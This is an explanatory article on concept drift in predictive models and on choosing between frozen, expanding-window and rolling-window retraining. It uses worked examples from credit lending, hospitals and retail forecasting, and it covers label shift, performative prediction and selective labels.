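# Concept drift and expanding-window retraining

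## Drift, retraining windows and tests on later data

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may fit a model to past loans to predict which applicants will default. If people with the same income, debts and credit score default more often a few years later, the model will underestimate their risk. A common remedy is expanding-window retraining, in which the bank periodically refits the model on all the loans it has collected so far, so the training set grows each time. The bank could also leave the model unchanged or retrain it on recent loans only. The best choice depends on how the world has changed, and the bank can find out only by checking predictions against later data.

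### A model's loss at time t

For a loan, the inputs x are what the lender knows about the applicant on the day of the decision, and the outcome y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. The loans of period t come from a joint probability distribution $P_t(x, y)$. If that distribution never changed, old loans would be as useful as new ones for predicting next year's defaults, and a larger training set would always be preferable.

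Let f be the model and $\ell$ a penalty for a single prediction, for instance the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the 0 or 1 that followed. The loss of the model at time t is its average penalty on data from that period:

$$L_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The model $f$ is fixed over time, but its loss $L_t(f)$ can rise because $P_t$ changes. Out-of-sample loss estimates $L_t(f)$ using data later than any used to build the model.

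A higher loss does not prove that the model is out of date, since some periods are harder to predict than others. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, fitted default models to loans that the American online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate was 15.6% in the first group and 23.3% in the second, and the models' squared error rose by 0.047 to 0.049. But simply predicting each year's default rate for every applicant would also have raised the error by 0.047, from 0.132 to 0.179, because outcomes are harder to predict when the default rate is closer to 50%. Retraining can recover only the part of the loss that a better model would have avoided. Here that part was small, as the error of models fitted to 2016 loans was only about 0.008 lower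 than that of the old models on the same test loans.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, and the names for the kinds of drift follow from which factor moves:

$$P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y)$$

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the bank starts advertising to students and the share of young applicants doubles, but a 23-year-old with a given income and debts is as risky as before. A model with the right probability for every type of applicant would remain accurate. Real models are approximations that fit best where the training data were dense, so a shift toward rare types of applicant can still raise the loss.

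*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, defaults become more common, but defaulters and repayers each look like those of earlier years. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default are then multiplied by the same factor for every applicant. With the two LendingClub rates, that factor is (0.233/0.767) ÷ (0.156/0.844), or about 1.64, so an applicant whose risk used to be 10% now has a risk of about 15%. The old model's probabilities are all too low, but it ranks applicants as well as before, and multiplying its predicted odds by 1.64 corrects the probabilities.

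*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x). Suppose interest rates jump and homeowners with variable-rate mortgages begin to default more, while tenants with the same credit score do not. The old model now ranks people in the wrong order, and no single correction factor can fix the ranking. Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, as the arithmetic above shows, so the two overlap, but label shift has its own name because it is much easier to correct.

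Types of drift are harder to tell apart in real data than their definitions suggest. In the LendingClub test, the models ranked the 2016 applicants no worse than the 2013 ones, and adding a single constant to the log-odds removed 64% to 93% of the error in the probabilities. That looks like label shift, but Shoeibi and colleagues decline to name a cause. The public file contains only loans that had already ended, and it records neither their length nor the date of the snapshot. A default can close a loan years before full repayment would, so a recent group of loans may show too many defaults because its good loans are still running. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from how the file was put together.

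Researchers define concept drift in different ways. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines it as any change in the joint distribution, and calls a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also uses the broad definition, partly because these changes tend to occur together and partly because a growing number of publications use it. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out another convention, in which "dataset shift" covers all of these changes and "concept shift" means a change in P(y|x). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) called the terminology "non-uniform and inconsistently applied", and it still is. From here on, concept drift means only a change in P(y|x).

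The narrow sense of concept drift is worth keeping because a lender can see new kinds of applicant in the inputs at once, but can see a change in P(y|x) only when outcomes arrive. For loans, that takes 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Gama and colleagues illustrate the pace of change with a sensor in a chemical plant. If an engineer replaces it with one calibrated differently, the meaning of the readings changes immediately. If the old sensor wears out, its readings drift over months. Old and new patterns can also alternate for a while, as when a newspaper reader who is losing interest in a subject keeps going back to it. Old patterns can also return, as they do in fashion and, for lenders, with each recession. A single freak reading is noise, and a model that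 adapted to it would get worse.

Webb and colleagues point out that a series of small sudden drifts is hard to distinguish from one gradual drift. They propose numerical measures of drift and use them to define each type formally. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its path length is the total distance covered in between. A recession that comes and goes may produce a drift with a magnitude near zero and a long path. In that case, loans from the previous recession can be more useful to a bank than last year's loans.

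Econometricians call a sudden change at one date a structural break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, model it as a regression whose coefficients are $\beta_1$ up to a date $T_1$ and $\beta_2$ afterwards, possibly with a different amount of noise on each side. Chow published a test for a break at a known date in 1960, Brown, Durbin and Evans published tests for a break at an unknown date in 1975, and Bai and Perron dealt with several breaks at once in 1998. Most of this work was about finding breaks, and how much past data a forecaster should use after one had received less attention. Pesaran and Timmermann took up that question and concluded that data from before the break can still be worth keeping, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias.

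Machine learning researchers came to the same problem separately. Gama and colleagues trace the idea of concept drift to papers by Schlimmer and Granger in 1986 and by Widmer and Kubat in 1996. Widmer and Kubat built a family of algorithms called FLORA, whose original version kept a fixed number of the latest examples and rebuilt its model from them at each step. The problem also came up in business forecasting, where Tashman, in 2000, treated the choice between fixed and rolling windows and the choice of when to re-estimate a model as separate parts of designing a forecasting test.

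### What each scheme trains on

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, arranged 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 in a yearly timeline. They fitted a *frozen model* on all loans from before 2010 and never updated it. They also used a three-year *rolling window*, moving it forward and refitting the model every year. The table adds an *expanding window* on the same timeline. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) also uses an expanding window, training a new model each year on all prior years and testing it on the next.

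| Year of the loans to predict | Frozen model | Expanding window | Three-year rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2007–2009 | 2007–2009 | 2007–2009 |
| 2011 | 2007–2009 | 2007–2010 | 2008–2010 |
| 2015 | 2007–2009 | 2007–2014 | 2012–2014 |
| 2016 | 2007–2009 | 2007–2015 | 2013–2015 |
| 2018 | 2007–2009 | 2007–2017 | 2015–2017 |

All three start out identical. Suppose a break occurs at the beginning of 2015. The models for 2015 all miss it. For 2016, one of the three years in the rolling window comes from after the break, compared with one of the nine in the expanding window. By 2018 the rolling window contains nothing from before the break, while eight of the eleven years in the expanding window still do. The expanding window adjusts more slowly than the rolling window, especially when it has a long history behind it. If there was no break, the eleven years are an advantage, because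 the model has far more loans to learn from.

*Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) sets out the assumptions behind each scheme. Freezing a model makes sense if the first sample was sufficient and the parameters are constant. Using an expanding window assumes that new data contain information the model needs. A rolling window discards old data, so it can accommodate slow drift without requiring the forecaster to locate a break.

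The names vary by field here too. Econometricians speak of fixed, recursive and rolling methods, where "recursive" means an expanding window. A tutorial by the statistics software company Stata uses these labels. Data stream researchers call a window with a fixed starting point a landmark window.

The table leaves out the delay before a bank learns how its loans end. On 1 January 2015, the bank does not know how its 2014 loans will end. If its loans run for three years, the newest year with complete outcomes is 2011, so every training window ends three years earlier than the table shows.

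### The window and the retraining interval

The *retraining interval* is the time between one fit and the next, and it is a separate choice from how much history goes into each fit. In the timeline above, it is one year for both the expanding and the rolling window. A bank could instead keep the expanding window and retrain every three years, in 2010, 2013 and 2016. Because a retrained model is frozen until the next fit, the bank's predictions for 2015 would then come from a model whose newest loans date from 2012.

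*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) uses r for the retraining interval, the number of new data points that pass before the next training. With r = 1 the forecaster retrains after every observation, and with r = T, where T is the length of the test period, it never retrains. Confusingly, the paper also calls r a "retrain window". A companion study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), also calls the intervals it compares "retraining windows", but it treats the choice between a fixed-length and an expanding training window separately.

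Confusing the training window with the retraining interval leads to wrong conclusions. Rahman and Tabassum compare a frozen model with one refit each year on a rolling three-year window. The refit model is trained on newer loans and also lacks the old ones, so if it does better, the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Adding a model refit each year on an expanding window would separate the two effects, since it differs from the frozen model only by the new loans and from the rolling-window model only by the old ones.

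### Why a random split hides drift

The usual way to test a model is to hold back a random share of the data, say a fifth, fit the model to the rest and score it on the held-back part. If the data are loans from 2013 to 2016, both parts contain 2016 loans, so the model has already learned the 2016 default rate when it is scored on that year. Both parts are samples from the same average of the four years' distributions, and the score estimates the loss on that average. A bank that wants to lend in 2017 needs the loss under $P_{2017}$. Training on loans up to some date and scoring on later ones tests the model as the bank will use it, on loans made after its training data.

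*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared shuffled tests with date-ordered ones using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Date-ordered tests often have smaller training sets in their early rounds, which alone would lower their scores, so the shuffled tests used training sets of the same sizes. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, shuffling raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. On 92 sets of currency prices, used as a control because nobody expects them to contain an exploitable pattern, the difference was −0.006. The average for the 14 is fragile, though. Only 57% of them showed any inflation, and the largest gap, 0.12 for credit-card fraud on a sample of 20,000 rows, shrank to 0.013 on the full 284,000.

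In *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset for predicting flight delays, random splits gave an AUC 0.057 higher than date-based splits, on average across the models tried. Random splits can also change which model looks best. In *TabReD* (2024), a set of benchmarks built from dated tables, the ranking of model families differed between random and date-based tests. Models made of many decision trees did relatively better on the random tests, possibly because they exploited clues about the date.

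In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arrange model scores in a grid. Each row is a model trained on all data up to period i, and each column is a test period j. Where j is no later than i, they score the model on examples held out of training, and these scores can be excellent even if the model fails on later data. Only the cells with j later than i contain out-of-sample loss.

A single split by date gives only one test period, which may have been unusually easy or hard to predict. *Rolling-origin evaluation* uses several test periods. The *forecast origin* is the date on which someone makes a prediction, and the model may use no data from after that date. The tester moves the origin forward step by step and scores each round of predictions on what came next. "Rolling" describes only the origin, so the training window can either expand or keep a fixed length.

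## How a model trained once loses accuracy

A frozen model's loss can rise for five common reasons. Inputs can move into a region the model never fitted well. One outcome can become more common. The relation between inputs and outcome can change. The model may have relied on a pattern that held for only a few years. Its own predictions may have changed how people behave. Real data usually contain several of these at once, but the distinction matters because retraining fixes the first four and can worsen the last.

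### Inputs from a region the model fits badly

Suppose the true risk of default is x², where x is an applicant's debt divided by yearly income. A bank fits a straight line to its past applicants, whose ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The best line is about 0.5x − 0.04, and for those applicants it is never wrong by more than about 4 percentage points. Then people with higher ratios start to apply. P(y|x) has not changed, but for x = 0.9 the line predicts a risk of 41% when the true risk is 81%.

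If the bank had fitted a curve with a squared term, it could have found the right relation from the old applicants, and its prediction for x = 0.9 would be 81%. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces the general result to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. When the family of candidate models contains the true relation, ordinary fitting finds it wherever the inputs lie. When it doesn't, fitting finds the best approximation for the old inputs, which can be a poor one for the new. *Importance weighting* addresses this by weighting each old case by how much more common its inputs have become. But it needs some old cases in the new region, and the bank has none above 0.5. Gogolashvili and colleagues extend the result to much more flexible models. The shift affects these less because they can approximate the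 true relation more closely, but a smooth model still can't reproduce a sudden jump in risk.

Even a model of the right form has to estimate its parameters, and old data may pin them down poorly where the new inputs lie. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show that the loss above that of the true relation is then roughly

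$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

Here n is the number of old cases, and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how sharply a typical old or new case determines the parameters. For a line through the origin with equal noise everywhere, the trace is the average of x² over the new inputs divided by its average over the old ones. If x moves from the range 0–0.5 to the range 0.5–1, that ratio is 7, so the bank needs seven times as many old cases to predict as well as it did before the shift. The harm still shrinks toward zero as n grows, and no other method that uses only the old labels improves on this by more than a constant factor.

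### An outcome that becomes more common

As an example of label shift, suppose a hospital has a model for the probability that a feverish patient has influenza, fitted in months when 2% of such patients had it. In an outbreak, 20% do. If influenza patients look the same as before, the correction worked out earlier for the LendingClub default rates applies here too. Written for probabilities instead of odds, it multiplies each outcome's old probability by the ratio of its new to its old frequency and rescales the results to add up to one:

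$$P_{new}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{old}(y \mid x)\,P_{new}(y)/P_{old}(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_{old}(y' \mid x)\,P_{new}(y')/P_{old}(y')}$$

If a model was trained when 2% of patients had influenza and 20% now have it, a patient's score of 10% is too low. The weight for influenza is 0.10 × (0.20/0.02) = 1.00, and the weight for no influenza is 0.90 × (0.80/0.98) = 0.73. The corrected probability of influenza is 1.00/1.73, or 58%. A doctor who prescribes antivirals above 50% would have sent this patient home without them based on the old score.

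Even the best possible model for the old data can lose accuracy when the data changes. In an example from *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), one class grows from half of all cases to 80%. Cases that the ideal old classifier gives a 50% chance of being in that class now belong to it 80% of the time.

The correction requires the new frequency of influenza, which the hospital can estimate before any diagnosis is confirmed. Suppose the model flags 80% of influenza patients and 10% of the others. If it now flags 24% of all patients, the share π with influenza satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 20%. If a new strain also changes the symptoms, and therefore P(x|y), both the estimate and the correction fail.

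### A rule that no longer holds

In the earlier example of concept drift, a jump in interest rates hurt homeowners with variable-rate mortgages but not tenants. Suppose the jump raises the homeowners' default rate from 5% to 20%, while the tenants' rate stays at 10%. A model trained before the jump will still predict 5% for homeowners and 10% for tenants. A bank that uses it and lends only when the predicted risk is below 8% will keep accepting homeowners and refusing tenants, who are now the safer group.

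The overall default rate has doubled from 7.5% to 15%, so the label-shift correction multiplies everyone's odds of default by 2.18. This gives estimated default rates of about 10% for the homeowners and 19% for the tenants. The average is right, but the estimates for both groups are off by almost ten points.

Whether such an event counts as concept drift depends on which variables the bank records. P(y|x) changed here because x doesn't include the interest rate. If the model had used the rate, and its training data had covered an earlier period of high rates, the same event would have been a covariate shift that the model could handle. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into the part due to shifted inputs and the part due to a changed P(y|x), so that analysts can choose a remedy. Reweighting existing data may be enough for shifted inputs,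 but a changed P(y|x) calls for finding the missing variable or collecting new data.

### Clues that work for one period

Suppose a classifier can use either of two features. The first predicts the correct label 80% of the time in every period. The second does so 95% of the time in the training years and 55% of the time afterwards. On held-out data from the training years, a model using the second feature scores 15 points higher, so we would choose it. Its accuracy then falls to 55%, while a model using the first feature would have stayed at 80%. This is concept drift in the strict sense, because P(y|x) has changed, but the training data also contained a stable relation that the model could have used.

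Holzinger and Colletti looked for this pattern in three dated collections. They call their grid of training cutoffs and test periods a *temporal drift matrix*, M, where $M_{ij}$ is the score on period j of a model trained through period i. Three numbers summarize it:

$$\mathrm{ID} = \operatorname{mean}_i M_{ii}, \qquad \mathrm{Fut} = \operatorname{mean}_{j>i} M_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Dec} = \mathrm{ID} - \mathrm{Fut}$$

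The *in-distribution score* (ID) is the average over held-out examples from the newest period in each training set. The *future score* (Fut) is the average over all cells in which the test period comes after the training data. The *decay* (Dec) is ID minus Fut, with the sign reversed for error measures, so a positive decay always means worse performance on future data.

The longest collection holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell from a small image whether the student is male or female. The 21 models include multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in assumptions about how an image is laid out; convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect small local patterns anywhere in the image; and residual networks (ResNets), which are CNNs with shortcuts between layers. They also include vision transformers and nine encoders that other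 groups had pretrained on large image collections. Holzinger and Colletti added only a final layer to these encoders. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | In-distribution | Future | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, small | 98,000 | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| MLP, large | 2.1 million | 85 | 73 | 12 |
| CNN, small | 94,000 | 87 | 75 | 12 |
| CNN, medium | 542,000 | 92 | 78 | 14 |
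| CNN, large | 2.1 million | 93 | 79 | 14 |
| ResNet, large | 2.1 million | 90 | 76 | 14 |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 21.6 million | 66 | 58 | 8 |

The two larger CNNs start near 93% accuracy and lose almost 14 points, while the smallest MLP starts much lower and loses 7. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the kind of feature each network learns. They argue that a CNN learns the local details that best separate the sexes in its training years, and that those details become less useful as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Their evidence is saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the CNN's sensitivity narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes, while the MLP's stayed spread over the whole frame, including the background. The maps don't establish that the details at those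 spots are what drifted, and Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive.

Their practical advice is that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after deployment. But the large CNN has the highest future accuracy of all 21 models, 17 points above the small MLP, so it would still be the best choice for somebody leaving a model in place.

Network size also explains some of the pattern. The small CNN loses five points more than the small MLP, which has almost the same number of parameters, so network type does seem to matter. But the large MLP loses as much as the small CNN. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that type and size remain partly confounded because they did not match the families for size. They ran five random seeds on the portraits and three on the text collections, did no significance tests, and put more weight on differences between families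 than on the exact ranking.

The decay score also reflects factors other than aging. Early training dates have more later years to test on, so the first quarter of the dates supplies about 44% of the future cells but only 25% of the in-distribution ones. Models trained only on the earliest portraits had very little data and scored near 50%, which is chance, so their extra weight lowers the future average. Some years are also harder to classify than others. CNNs trained through 1944 lost 17 points on later years, but those trained through 1978 did 5 points better on later years than on 1978 itself, whose portraits were evidently hard to classify. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks more generally because falling accuracy on them doesn't separate harder periods from a failure to adapt. Errors can also fall while drift grows, as they did in one *TabReD* dataset on loan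 defaults, although a model trained on data from the later period would have done better still.

Models were trained to predict star ratings on 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The error of recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, grew by up to 0.128, while the error of a simple network that ignores word order grew by 0.075 to 0.089. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, the networks that ignore word order ended up more accurate on later reviews than the recurrent ones. Averaged over all training dates, however, the best recurrent network was more accurate.

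On abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, sorted into seven subject areas, almost every model family started at an AUC of 97 or 98 and lost about 3 points. Holzinger and Colletti reason that the word representations shared by all the trained networks already make the subject easy to identify, so the networks gained nothing from period-specific features and had none to lose. Those representations come from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, so a classifier "trained through 2008" benefited from text written long after 2008. A classifier actually built in 2008 would probably have lost more.

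### What new labels repair

Retraining fixes all four of these problems once the training set contains enough labeled cases from the new conditions. With an expanding window, this can take a while because the old cases stay in the training set. The bank that fitted a straight line would predict 81% for x = 0.9 if it refitted the line to the new applicants alone, but 73% if it pooled them with an equal number of old ones. A model with the right curve needs no retraining, although more data would make its estimates more precise.

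Retraining on an expanding window helps the hospital more slowly than the Bayes correction. If each month brings the same number of patients, nine months at 2% influenza and one month at 20% average 3.8%, so the retrained model's scores are still far too low. The hospital can apply the Bayes correction as soon as it has an estimate of the new frequency, and can reverse it just as quickly when the outbreak ends.

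A model ranks homeowners as riskier than tenants only after more than a third of its training loans come from after the interest-rate rise. Before that, the homeowners' pooled default rate stays below 10%. The misleading clue becomes less accurate than the stable one once more than 37.5% of the training cases come from the later period, because its pooled accuracy then falls below 80%.

### Predictions that change the outcome

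*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies *performative* predictions, which influence their own outcomes, unlike those discussed so far. For example, if a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant whom its model classifies as risky, the higher payments make default more likely. Frequent retraining is the usual response to the drift that performative predictions cause.

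"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) includes an example that, restated in terms of loans, shows how repeated retraining can bring a model's predictions in line with outcomes. Let x be +1 for a risky applicant and −1 for a safe one. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θx. Borrowers then default with probability ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where the last term is their reaction to the model. Without a model, 70% of risky borrowers default, so the first model has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70% for them. The bank sets its rates accordingly, and 74% default. The retrained model has θ = 0.24 and predicts 74%, but 74.8% default. With further retraining, θ converges to 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and 75% default.

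Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. The bank's predictions are now accurate, but they have made risky borrowers default five points more often than they would have without the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the same problem in medicine, where a model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm through the decisions it prompts. The model with θ = ⅓ has the lowest loss, lower than the stable model's, because it pushes the two groups further apart and so makes their outcomes easier to predict.

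Retraining isn't guaranteed to converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the data respond only mildly to the model, meaning that εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε is how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, β is how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining can cycle forever.

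Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. Suppose a video would get 10 minutes of viewing on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds β minutes, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If each retraining uses the latest data, the next prediction is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{10 + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

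where δ is a penalty on large predictions that the platform can choose. With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the predictions run 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20. With β = 1.2 they run 10, 22, 36.4 and grow without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 makes them converge again, to 12.5. That is half of the 25 minutes people then watch, but if β is the same for all videos, the predictions still rank them by quality. A negative β describes traffic forecasts, where drivers crowd onto the road the forecast called clear, and predictions then swing from side to side. They settle only if |β| is below 1 + δ.

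Hardt also shows how to calculate β from three successive models. In the first sequence, β = (17.5 − 15)/(15 − 10) = 0.5. The calculation doesn't work if tastes or the strength of the feedback also change, so a platform can't easily separate ordinary drift from its own influence. The analysis assumes unlimited data and, in its basic form, a linear response.

In medicine the feedback usually works in the opposite direction, because a warning prompts somebody to prevent the outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see high risk scores for patients who take the drug and stop prescribing it to them, so admissions fall. A new model fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

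Retraining can make matters worse when doctors act on a model's risk score. Suppose a patient's risk of needing emergency care is 30% if doctors do nothing and 10% if they act. Doctors act when the score is 20% or more. The first score is 30%, so doctors act and the risk falls to 10%. The updated score is 10%, so doctors stop acting and 30% of the next group need emergency care. The score then alternates between the two values, one of the outcomes that Liley and colleagues prove possible. If doctors react more weakly, the score settles at the risk that remains after they have responded to it. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce a score that performs worse in use.

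Both results assume that each update uses only the latest data. An expanding window would make the swings smaller, because the average of all past outcomes moves toward 20%. But that average is inaccurate for both treated and untreated patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a study of feedback loops in healthcare in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on only recent data.

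Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such loops with records of 130,000 critical care admissions, varying how often doctors followed the model and how well their interventions worked. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining. A mortality model built after the hospital had begun to use a separate model for acute kidney injury lost 8% to 15%, so when one model improves care, the resulting data can be less suitable for training another.

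Liley and colleagues discuss a remedy called a *hold-out set*, a group of patients for whom nobody computes a score, so that their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs this kind of data. However, patients in the group go without a warning that might have helped them.

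People can also deliberately adapt to a model. Loan applicants may open or close credit lines to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Fraudsters and malware authors change their methods to get past the model in use.

### Applicants who never get a label

A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan. This is the problem of *selective labels*, and it affects any model whose predictions determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose the bank rejects a group in 2010 because it looks risky, and the group later becomes safe. No loans to that group will enter the training set, so retraining will not correct the mistake. The mistake also doesn't show up in the bank's out-of-sample loss, which covers only loans the bank made. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) writes that the evaluation data come from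 "the very decision system we seek to improve".

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the right model as the model family allows, even when nobody reacts to the model and nothing in the world changes. In its example, every applicant would repay, and 90% have x = −1 while 10% have x = +1. The model's score is θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum, and the bank accepts scores of zero or more. With labels for everyone, the best θ is 0, which treats both groups alike. Starting from any θ above 0, the bank accepts only the 10%, sees all of them repay, and raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives the other 90% a repayment probability of 5%.

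They also simulated a lender that retrained 400 times on 100,000 applicants per round, with credit scores that changed in response to its decisions. Their own method came closer to the model that full labels would have produced than retraining on accepted applicants did. Adding data from earlier deployed models, through a technique designed to speed up convergence, made almost no difference, which suggests an expanding window wouldn't solve the problem either.

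Lenders often use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from accepted ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. Under a strict cutoff, some kinds of applicant never get a loan, so there are no accepted cases to reweight, just as there were none above a debt ratio of 0.5.

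Valdrighi and colleagues instead put upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's repayment probability, based on similar applicants whom the bank accepted at some point, and train the model against the worst case within those limits. Old data do help here, because every group the bank once accepted narrows the limits. The method also needs an estimate of how quickly repayment rates can vary between similar applicants, which can't be obtained from accepted loans alone. In one experiment, they estimate this from a few applicants accepted at random, some of whom would default.

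## What old data add to and take from a retrained model

After a break, the old cases in an expanding window bias the model toward conditions that have ended. They also make its estimates more stable, because a model fitted to only a few cases picks up a lot of their noise. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the break, the amount of noise and the number of cases before and after it. For the simplest model, a single average, the two effects can be compared with a few lines of algebra.

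### One average and one break

Suppose a shop forecasts tomorrow's sales of a product as the average of its past daily sales. Daily sales vary around a level with variance σ². The level stayed the same for $n_1$ days, then jumped by δ, and $n_2$ days have passed since. The forecast's *excess error* is the expected squared distance between the forecast and the current level, which leaves out the daily noise that no forecast can avoid.

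If the shop averages all its days, a share $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$ of them come from the old level, and the average misses the new level by that share of δ. The average also has a random error with variance $\sigma^2/(n_1+n_2)$. The excess error is the squared bias plus this variance. If the shop averages only the days since the break, it has no bias but a larger variance:

$$E_{\text{all}} = \left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad E_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}$$

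The full history gives the smaller error when

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}$$

The table shows this for σ = 1 and 900 days of data before the break. The frozen model is the average of those 900 days. The last column shows the window that would be best if the shop knew the date and size of the break. That window includes some days from before the break.

| Break δ | Days since the break | Frozen | Expanding | New days only | Best window (old days kept) |
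|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 (900) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.0111 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 (100) |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.0111 | 0.0076 | 0.0050 | 0.0044 (67) |
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.0111 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 (53) |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.0911 | 0.0739 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 (6) |

With the small break, the expanding window has a lower error than training on the new days alone until day 112, but by day 900 its error is almost three times as large. With the larger break, its error is already more than seven times as large at day 100. The expanding window beats the frozen model in every row, and it always will after a single break, because the added days shrink both the bias and the variance.

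Old data can reduce the shop's expected squared error by at most σ²/n₂, which is 0.01 after 100 days. They can increase it by almost δ², which has no upper limit. Daily noise adds 1 to the expected squared error of every forecast. For δ = 0.1, the total at day 100 is 1.0091 with old data and 1.0100 without them, a difference that no realistic test would detect. For δ = 0.3, the totals are 1.0739 and 1.0100, a gap of about 6%.

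The shop can't easily tell whether its break is below the threshold. The square root of the right-hand side of the inequality, times σ, is the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. Using the full history is therefore better exactly when the break is smaller than the standard error of the shop's estimate of it. A conventional 5% significance test would detect a break of that size only about 17% of the time, and a break twice as large about half the time. The shop will therefore miss many breaks that make old data harmful, even if it knows which date to test.

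The same arithmetic applies to a default rate, where the noise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), or 0.36 at LendingClub's 2013 rate of 15.6%. With 900 old loans and 100 new ones, the full history estimates the new rate better unless the rate has moved by more than about 3.8 points. With 90,000 old loans and 10,000 new ones, the threshold drops to 0.4 points. A lender with many recent loans gains almost nothing from old ones when estimating a single overall rate. Old loans help more with small groups of borrowers and with complex models that have few new cases per parameter.

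### Slow drift

Often there is no break, and the level just wanders. Suppose it moves every day by a random step with variance q, a process called a random walk, and the shop averages the last w days. A step taken k days ago is missing from the w − k earlier days in the window, so the average lags by a share (w − k)/w of that step. Summing the variances of these lags over all the steps in the window gives about qw/3, and the excess error is

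$$E(w) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \frac{qw}{3}, \qquad w^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{3}{q}}$$

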